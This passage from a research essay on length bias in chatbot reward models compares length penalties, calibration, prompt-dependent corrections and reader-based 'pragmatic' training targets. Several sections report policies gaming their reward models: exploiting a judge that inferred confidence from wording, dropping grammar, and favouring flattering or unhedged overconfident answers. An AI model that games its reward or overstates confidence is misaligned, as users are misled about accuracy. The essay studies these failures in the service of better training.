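| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

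After calibration, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers. Calibration also lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on those problems from 71.5% to 67.9%. We might expect these results if a single curve mixes up differences between prompts with differences between answers.

Removing the length direction worked better on four of the five reward models. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop that method, and the team ran calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. The win rates after calibration are all within two points of 50%, so the failures are small. More importantly, the correlation that affected the choice remained even though the overall correlation nearly vanished.

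The same paper surveys 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning, not all of them about length. Five show true quality falling in at least one setting, though for two of them the only evidence is from the new tests. Twelve report better policies but don't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The other thirteen don't isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. Most of these methods may well have worked, but their published evidence doesn't establish that they removed a bias without shifting it to another feature.

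### What a penalty might remove first

One way a length penalty could lead to overconfidence is by encouraging a model to drop hedges such as "probably", which show how good the speaker's evidence is. In pragmatics, Grice's maxims of Quality forbid saying things without adequate evidence, and a hedge lets a speaker give a likely answer without breaking that rule. Hedges are easy to drop because they take only a word or two, and the sentence stays grammatical and on the same topic without them.

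Suppose a cook who reads "six minutes" is 95% sure that the time is right, while one who reads "probably six minutes" is 60% sure. If the chatbot's answers of this kind are right 60% of the time, adding "probably" raises the expected log probability that the cook gives to the truth by 0.56, which is eleven times what the earlier egg example subtracts for each word. If the answers are right 95% of the time, adding "probably" lowers it by 0.33. A length penalty subtracts the same amount for the word in both cases.

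A policy under a length penalty should first drop words that add little reward, and hedges seem to add little. Lamparth and colleagues cite work in which reward models scored an identical answer higher when its stated confidence was higher, and other work in which they scored some hedged correct answers below confident wrong ones. Lamparth and colleagues themselves suggest that penalising length discourages hedging. If so, dropping a hedge would save tokens and might also raise the reward model's score.

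This is an interpretation, because nobody counted the hedges in these runs. If the reward model scores hedged answers lower, training without a penalty should also have made the policy more confident, but it didn't. The trivia test required a numerical probability, which a model can give without hedging words. And lost hedges don't explain why the model got more answers wrong. It may have stopped writing out some of the reasoning that helped it reach an answer.

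Researchers could test the idea by counting hedges in answers from each of the twelve runs and checking whether they disappeared from doubtful answers as often as from reliable ones. A better test would repeat the training without penalising hedging words. If stated confidence still rose, the loss of hedges couldn't be the main cause. Researchers could also check whether the reward model prefers confident answers among those of equal length, as Lamparth's team proposes.

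A length penalty could also favour flattery, since telling people they are right usually takes less explanation than telling them they are wrong. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training runs, however, the rate at which models gave in when a user challenged a correct answer didn't change significantly.

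### When a penalty is enough

A fixed penalty is the right correction if the reward model's only error is an additive length bonus, the bonus per token is the same for every prompt, and the developer has estimated it correctly. Then

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + wL(y)$$

and subtracting $wL(y)$ leaves the true reward. The policy can still write long answers when their content earns it, and the developer doesn't need a theory of conversation or any information about the reader.

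These conditions may hold closely enough in a narrow product, such as an assistant that answers similar questions from similar customers. A developer could estimate $w$ from pairs that differ only in padding, apply a mild penalty, and compare the trained policy's accuracy, confidence and refusals with those of a policy trained without it. The smaller penalty in Lamparth's experiment returned answers to roughly their original length without clear harm, and GR³ kept length almost constant with a very small penalty.

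The conditions are less likely to hold for a general chatbot. The length bonus flattens as answers grow, and the same reward model can favour longer answers to one kind of prompt and shorter answers to another. Corrections that use curves or group averages account for some of this variation. But when two people type the same question for different reasons, all of these corrections penalise an extra sentence equally for both, even if only one of them needs it.

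## Training targets based on what the reader needs

Under a target built on pragmatics, the score for an extra sentence would depend on what it does for this reader and how much effort it takes to read. Suppose $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, and $c$ is whatever else the system knows about the reader, such as earlier messages. The *pragmatic target* scores the answer as

$$T(x,y,c) = \sum_{D} P(D \mid x,c)\,V(D,y) \;-\; k\,E(y,c).$$

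$D$ is a purpose the reader might have, and $P(D \mid x,c)$ is how likely that purpose is. $V(D,y)$ measures how well a reader with that purpose would do after reading the answer. $E(y,c)$ is the effort of reading it, and $k$ is the weight on that effort. A fixed length penalty instead subtracts $\lambda L(y)$ from the reward.

Both $k$ and $\lambda$ penalise length, but for different reasons. The term $k$ accounts for the reader's time, so it would stay in the formula even if the rest of it were perfect. The penalty $\lambda$ mostly offsets an error in the reward model, so its right value depends on how large that error is.

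Two recent papers use similar formulas. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), which is about answering "why" questions, a cooperative speaker chooses the message that leads the listener to actions with the highest expected reward. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), which is about messages between language models, adds the cost of each message to the chance that the receiver will fail, multiplied by the loss from failing. If a reader can only succeed or fail, minimising that sum is the same as maximising the pragmatic target.

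### A café with a biased reward

In the earlier café example, naming a drink was worth the chance that the customer needed it, minus 0.15 for effort. Suppose one of the customers is a stranger, with chances of 0.6 for iced coffee, 0.3 for soda and 0.1 for wine, and another is a regular whose tastes the barista knows, with chances of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The best reply to the stranger named iced coffee and soda, but the best reply to the regular named only iced coffee.

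Now suppose a chatbot takes the orders, and its reward model overvalues every drink it names by an excess $e$. The developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ per drink. After training, the chatbot names a drink with chance $p$ if

$$p - 0.15 + e - \lambda > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \lambda < p - 0.15 + e.$$

Suppose the excess is 0.30 for both customers. With no penalty, the chatbot names all three drinks to both. It keeps the soda for the stranger only if the penalty is below $0.3 - 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45$, and drops the wine only if the penalty is above $0.1 - 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.25$. It keeps the coffee for the regular only if the penalty is below $0.95 - 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.10$, and drops the soda only if the penalty is above $0.04 - 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.19$. Any penalty between 0.25 and 0.45 therefore gives both customers the right reply, and the developer does not need pragmatics.

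The result changes if the excess is 0.10 for the stranger and 0.45 for the regular.

| Customer | Best reply | Penalties that work, excess 0.30 for both | Penalties that work, excess 0.10 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | Coffee and soda | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Regular | Coffee | 0.19 to 1.10 | 0.34 to 1.25 |

The ranges in the last column don't overlap, so no single penalty works for both customers. A penalty of 0.32 makes the answer too short for the stranger, who hears only about the coffee, and too long for the regular, who almost certainly wants coffee but hears about the soda as well.

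A reward model with no length bias can cause the same trouble. Suppose its estimates of how often customers in general need each drink are correct, but it ignores information about the person asking and so uses the stranger's probabilities for everybody. The stranger then gets the right reply only if the extra penalty is below 0.15, and the regular only if it is above 0.15. No single length penalty works for both, because a penalty can't supply the missing information about who is asking.

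The pragmatic target gives the right result for both customers because the example supplies the true probabilities and the true weight to give effort. In practice, someone has to estimate both, and the closest existing methods mostly estimate something easier.

### Pricing length by the prompt

One easier approach is to let the prompt decide how much length should count. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, start as ODIN does, with one output for quality and another for length. Where ODIN discards the length output, they restore it in an amount that depends on the prompt:

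$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

A third output, $g(x)$, is trained to estimate from the prompt how much length should count. The paper's examples are a request to explain something "like I'm five", where people supposedly want detail, and a question about what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct answer. The researchers trained the reward models on WebGPT, used each to train a policy, and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on an ordinary reward model.

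| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, "length-sensitive" pairs | Errors, "length-neutral" pairs | Policy's average tokens | Better / worse than ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

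The prompt-dependent policy did better than the ordinary policy while writing 33 fewer tokens on average, so a judge's preference for long answers can't explain its lead. Its lead over the policy from balanced data is harder to interpret, because that policy's answers were barely half as long.

The two middle columns are weaker evidence than their names suggest, because Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, not by what the question needed. Any reward model with a moderate preference for length would probably fall between the extremes in both columns. In a separate, more persuasive test, the researchers lengthened or shortened answers to forum questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, and measured how much the changes affected each reward model's output. The influence of length on the prompt-dependent model varied by topic in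 roughly the same way as its influence on people's ratings.

This method could solve the café problem if the prompt showed which customer was the regular, because $g(x)$ could penalise length more heavily in that conversation. The method draws nothing from pragmatics, although the paper opens with a line from Confucius about excess and deficiency that would suit Grice's two maxims of Quantity. It also adjusts only the penalty for length. The choice of which drink to describe still depends on the quality score, which was not trained to account for the customer's purpose.

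### Predicted ranges and stated limits

Another approach predicts a suitable length and rewards answers close to it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *ACE-RL* for long writing such as stories and reports. They collected 32,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots and had a large Qwen3 model assign each a target word count, which averaged 2,269. An answer within a set tolerance of the target gets the full length reward. Beyond that, the reward decays exponentially. For example, with a target of 500 words, a tolerance of 10% and a decay factor of 5, an answer of 450 to 550 words would score 1, while one of 400 or 600 words would score about 0.61.

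The same Qwen3 model wrote a checklist for each request, with five or six items on average. The overall reward is the average of the length score and the share of checklist items that the answer satisfies. Some items come from inferring what the person wants. When a user with seven hard disks asked for a storage layout that would protect against data loss, the checklist included whether the design left room for expansion, which the user hadn't mentioned. This is close to inferring a decision problem, as in pragmatics, though the method doesn't draw on that field.

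Training on this reward raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on WritingBench, a test of long-form writing, from 57.0 to 78.6. Using an AI judge's overall verdict as the reward instead raised it to 70.3. These scores don't show how much of the difference came from the length range and how much from the checklist. The reward also penalises answers equally for falling short of the range and for exceeding it. That suits a request for a 3,000-word story, but not a recipe, where a missing instruction can do more harm than an unnecessary sentence.

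The model need not guess the length if the user states it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), from Meta and New York University, argues that the right length of an answer is often undefined without context. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on the application and even on whether the person is reading a phone or a laptop. The paper's method adds a word limit to each prompt in a set of preference pairs:

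- If the longer answer had won, the method creates two pairs. In one, the limit allows both answers and the winner stays the same. In the other, the limit falls between their lengths, so the shorter answer becomes the winner.
- If the shorter answer had won, it remains the winner under both kinds of limit.

The original data came from human rankings. In the 2,977 pairs whose answers differed by at least ten words, the longer answer won 64% of the time. The new pairs break the link between length and winning, because the same answer can win under one length limit and lose under another.

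The table gives results for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. An AI judge compared its answers with a strong baseline, and any answer over the limit lost automatically.

| Training | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 216 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 45.0% | 7.7% | 178 |
| DPO with stated limits | 7.1% | 13.6% | 151 |

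The length penalty made answers shorter overall but couldn't fit them to a particular request. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, almost every answer from the ordinary DPO model exceeded them, and the penalised models showed a similar trend. The model trained on stated limits still broke fewer than 10% of them. When prompts gave no limit, it performed about as well as the ordinary DPO model.

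A word limit is useful evidence of how much effort a reader is willing to make, but not of what the reader needs. Few cooks know how many words they want. Even if the cook in La Paz asked for 20 words, that limit wouldn't determine whether the answer should mention altitude or offer encouragement.

### Rewarding what the answer lets a reader do

The methods closest to the pragmatic target give the answer to a reader and reward the writer if the reader succeeds. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) turned each sentence of a human summary into a fill-in-the-blank question and rewarded the model if its own summary helped to answer these questions. *MaxIM* (2026) applies a similar idea to long streams of text. One model keeps a running summary under a fixed token limit, and another model, which doesn't change during training, has to carry out a task using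 that summary. The token limit replaces the pragmatic target's penalty for effort.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, draw on pragmatics directly. They wanted to model how children learn language by being understood. A small speaker model reads a passage and summarises it, and a listener model answers a question using only the summary. The question plays the part of the question under discussion. If $s$ is the summary and $c$ the passage, the speaker's score is

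$$(1-\lambda)\times(\text{match with the correct answer}) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|s|}{|c|}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, a summary a fifth as long as the passage scores $0.7 - 0.06 = 0.64$ if the listener answers perfectly. Copying the whole passage scores $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.40$. Stöpler and colleagues point out that copying would be a winning strategy without a length penalty.

As a side effect, the length penalty led speakers to drop words such as "the" and "of" and write in a telegraphic style. The researchers also tried penalising *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected the text is to the listener, and this kept the speakers' grammar close to that of the original model. They had hoped to improve the speakers' grammar, but neither penalty did. The contrast is still useful for training chatbots. Word count is a poor measure of reading effort, because removing words can make a text harder to read.

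In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) built 6,201 preference pairs from a listener's choices. In their game, three language models act as "directors", who each see one side of a Lego structure and tell a fourth model, the "builder", which block to place or remove. On each turn, the builder uses a tool that estimates how far each instruction would advance the structure, then acts on one of them. That instruction becomes the preferred answer and another from the same turn becomes the rejected one, so preference depends on usefulness to the builder's task.

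The builder made fewer failed moves and more correct ones with Qwen directors trained on these pairs than with untrained directors. The trained directors did about as well as the stronger GPT-5.4-mini in the same role. The study also found that length is a bigger problem for some readers than for others. Longer messages from the untrained directors were associated with worse moves when GPT-4.1-mini was the builder, but the effect was undetectable when GPT-5.4-mini was the builder.

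VanderHoeven and colleagues also prove that, under their definitions, a listener can fully act on an instruction only if it follows all of Grice's maxims. The proof seems to claim too much about padding. Their formula compares what the instruction conveys with what the director knows and the board doesn't yet show. A director who supplies every missing detail but also describes correct blocks the builder can already see still gets a perfect score. The experiment is better evidence that extra words do harm than the proof is.

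*GLIMPSE* (2024) takes its score directly from the rational speech act model. It chooses summaries of scholarly peer reviews by the log probability that a listener could tell which review a summary describes, minus the cost of the summary. The paper notes that researchers set this cost to zero in most cases. That may do little harm when choosing among short extracts, but if a policy were trained on such a score, nothing in the score would limit the length of its answers.

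### Rubrics made from maxims

Instead of simulating a reader, developers could ask an AI judge whether an answer follows Grice's maxims. Miehling and colleagues rewrote the maxims as requirements for chatbots. Under their version of Quantity, a chatbot must give sufficient information and leave out unnecessary detail. *Not What, But How* (2026) audits how chatbots respond to online posts, partly by having a judge give each answer a yes or no on each of four maxims.

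*Amulet* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such rubrics help predict which of two answers people preferred. GPT-4o compared the answers on twelve maxims adapted from Miehling's list, then picked a winner. On one set of Anthropic's conversations, its pick matched people's preference 49.8% of the time, compared with 55.7% when it was asked only which answer was better. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers swapped places, so guessing would score about 25%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, the maxims did about as well as the plain question.

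The researchers then had the judge label each turn's *dialog act*, meaning what the turn does, such as asking, thanking or correcting. They used the maxims only when these labels gave no consistent verdict. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.6%, which they took as evidence that maxims catch distinctions that dialog acts miss. But an undecided case already counted as a failure, so breaking ties could not lower accuracy. On these conversations, the maxims settled a further 6.8% of cases, but got more of them wrong (4.0 points) than right (2.8 points). They did better on the other three datasets, where they were right on 57% to about 70% of the ties they broke.

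The study measured how often the judge's verdicts agreed with preference labels. Those labels may themselves favour length, so a judge that applied the maxims well could score badly by correctly disagreeing with them. The study didn't train any model on the verdicts.

Reflection AI trained a large chatbot on a rubric of this general kind. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that compares answers on nine qualities, including coverage, focus, clarity and understanding of the user's implicit needs. Coverage and focus correspond closely to the two maxims of Quantity, though the company arrived at them through its annotators' ratings. Although the rubric included the words "without tangents, filler or repetition", the judge still preferred longer answers, so the company had to subtract a linear length penalty from its verdicts.

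The company's human ratings suggest that a fixed weighting is difficult because what annotators value changes as answers improve. When they compared answers from early, weaker versions of Beam, their preferences depended most on coverage. For later, stronger versions, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. This may be because people mind missing information most, and start to notice padding once answers stop leaving things out.

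According to *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (2022), a survey of computational work, earlier attempts to program the maxims directly struggled because the maxims are vague and overlap. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that they can't guide a chatbot without an understanding of how they apply in a particular domain. The survey describes a more promising line of work in which behaviour that fits the maxims emerges from modelling speakers and listeners. This favours rewarding a reader's success over giving a judge a list of rules.

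### Can relevance be a number?

Relevance theorists doubt that anyone can measure relevance on a scale, because an answer that has more effect but takes more effort to process often can't be ranked against one that has less of both. A reward has to be a number, so this seems to be a serious problem for the pragmatic target.

Decision theory gives a partial answer, since it measures the value of information by how much it improves a decision. *A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) builds on this idea by grouping all states and observations that call for the same action, so a distinction that changes no decision has no value.

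This gives a number wherever a purpose has a measurable result, such as a cooked egg or a working program. But someone still has to choose how many seconds of reading a better egg is worth, as Sperber and Wilson said would be the case for an automaton. The choice needn't be precise, since the best replies in the café example stayed the same over a wide range of values.

Developers can also label two answers a tie, or leave the pair out of training, when a slight change in the penalty for length would reverse their ranking. Ramnath and colleagues recommend the same for preference data in general, after finding many pairs whose answers were equally plausible.

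The objection is stronger for questions with no practical result. Someone who asks about coral reefs out of curiosity has no task that a bad answer could spoil. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* replies that decision problems can be very abstract. But the more abstract they get, the more the "benefit" becomes somebody's opinion of the answer, which reward models already measure.

### Hidden purposes and different readers

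A chatbot rarely has information about why someone is asking a question. If two people type the same words and the system has no other information about them, no training target can make it treat them differently.

In that case, the pragmatic target adds a rule for compromise. Suppose the sentence about altitude takes four seconds to read, and a cook who needs it but doesn't get it spends six minutes boiling another egg. The sentence is then worth including if more than about one cook in 90 needs it. A length penalty tuned to remove padding could easily remove this sentence too. So the target can favour a longer answer than a penalty would, especially when the purpose is unclear.

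Knowing the purpose is also useful only if it could change which message is best. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* proves this for information about the receiver in general. Readers may differ greatly in how likely they are to misunderstand, but if the same message is best for all of them, the sender gains nothing by telling them apart.

The café example shows how to calculate the value of finding out what a customer wants. If the barista knew exactly which drink a customer needed, naming it would score 0.85. The best reply to the stranger scores 0.60 on average, so finding out what the stranger wants could raise the score by up to 0.25. The best reply to the regular already scores 0.80, so finding out would add only 0.05. If a clarifying question lowers the score by 0.15 because it takes time and annoys the customer, the barista should ask the stranger and just serve the regular.

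Teaching a model when to ask questions is harder than the arithmetic suggests. Reflection AI trained Beam on tasks in which a simulated user withheld information, so the model had to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, so the company had to add a penalty for them.

Estimating $P(D \mid x,c)$ requires good guesses about people. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini's guesses about customers' goals, they assumed that every goal was equally likely beforehand and that there was no penalty for using more words. These assumptions were good enough to predict which drinks people mention, but training a chatbot to be brief would require estimates of how likely each goal is beforehand and how large the penalty for extra words should be.

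### Would the judge still favour length?

An AI judge that estimates how useful an answer is may rate longer answers as more useful. Beam's judge did something like this despite its rubric. Judges can also be too strict. When Tsvilodub and colleagues asked a language model which maxims a remark had broken, it flagged nearly all of them, while people were much more reluctant to see a violation. A policy trained on such a judge's scores might leave out remarks that no reader minds.

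The best way to counter the preference for longer answers is to score what readers do with an answer. If a listener has to use it to pick a block or respond to a question, the result is either right or wrong, and the answer gets no credit for seeming thorough. This works for tasks with a checkable result.

When a judge is unavoidable, knowing the reader's purpose at least lets us measure the judge's bias. Suppose a judge scores the egg answer 0.9 higher with the altitude sentence when the cook lives in La Paz, and 0.3 higher when the cook lives in Rotterdam. The sentence is useless in Rotterdam, so the 0.3 must be bias. If the bias is the same in both cities, the sentence is worth 0.6 in La Paz. We can't do this subtraction with ordinary preference pairs, because they don't record who the answers were for. The method's main weakness is that it assumes equal bias, and the café example shows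 what goes wrong when the bias differs.

### Gaming a richer target

A policy could exploit any part of the pragmatic target. Stöpler and colleagues' speakers cut their word count by dropping grammar. The same paper cites earlier work in which speakers drifted away from normal language by exploiting the quirks of a fixed listener. A chatbot trained with a simulated cook could likewise learn phrases that make the simulation choose "six minutes" but mean little to a person.

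In the first version of Beam's large-scale training recipe, scores for open-ended conversation peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. On factual questions, an early reward gave confident correct answers the most credit and confident wrong ones the least, with hedged answers in between. The judge inferred confidence from wording, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection AI replaced this reward with a simpler one that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more likely than not to be right.

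Some of the company's defences would suit a pragmatic target. It collected fresh human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest version of the model, because the old ratings no longer described the text the policy was producing. It also used one grader to penalise unnecessary content and another to penalise withheld content, such as a clarifying question in place of an answer, so the policy couldn't avoid a penalty by swapping one fault for the other. Training against several different simulated readers should also help, because a phrase that exploits one is less likely to exploit them all.

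A policy can also game a length penalty, and one form of this is called bias substitution. But the penalty has only one part to monitor, while the pragmatic target has three: a guess at the purpose, an estimate of the benefit and a measure of effort. The policy can exploit an error in any of them. The penalty's simplicity is a real advantage, and only an experiment can show whether the pragmatic target's closer match to what the reader needs outweighs it.

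### A fair comparison

Such an experiment would train three policies from the same base model, with the same prompts and amount of computation. The first would use an ordinary reward with a carefully tuned length penalty, and the second would use a pragmatic target. The third would use a prompt-dependent correction like Bu's, to test whether a better correction for length is enough without any model of the reader.

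The policies should write answers of the same average length. Otherwise one might win by being shorter or longer. At equal length, any difference must come from how each policy distributes its words. In the café, if half the customers are strangers and half are regulars, the pragmatic target names 1.5 drinks on average. With the unequal excesses, the penalty of 0.32 also gives an average of 1.5. But the pragmatic replies include the drink the customer needs 92.5% of the time, and the penalised replies only 79.5%.

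The readers should be people whose purposes are known. Researchers could give two groups the same question to type but different tasks, such as boiling an egg at sea level or at 3,600 metres. An earlier message would reveal the purpose for some participants but not for others. As a check, researchers should sometimes give the pragmatic policy the wrong reader's details. If its answers still helped just as much, its advantage would not come from tailoring them to the reader.

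Three measurements would cover the main claims:

- **Task success:** whether the reader boils the egg properly, fixes the program or buys the right ticket.
- **Reading time:** how long the reader spends on the answer, which also catches text that is short but hard to follow.
- **Calibration:** whether readers who feel sure they have the right answer are right more often than those who feel unsure, and whether the same holds for the confidence the model expresses.

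The experiment would be large but affordable. Researchers would need about 1,250 readers per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task success from 70% to 75%. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

None of the studies of these methods ran this comparison, though another team may have. Bu and colleagues came closest in their training setup, applying several corrections to the same starting model, but the resulting policies produced answers of different lengths, and GPT-4o judged them. VanderHoeven and colleagues measured success at a real task, but their listeners were language models and they had no length-penalised policy for comparison. The café experiments involved people and known purposes but no training.
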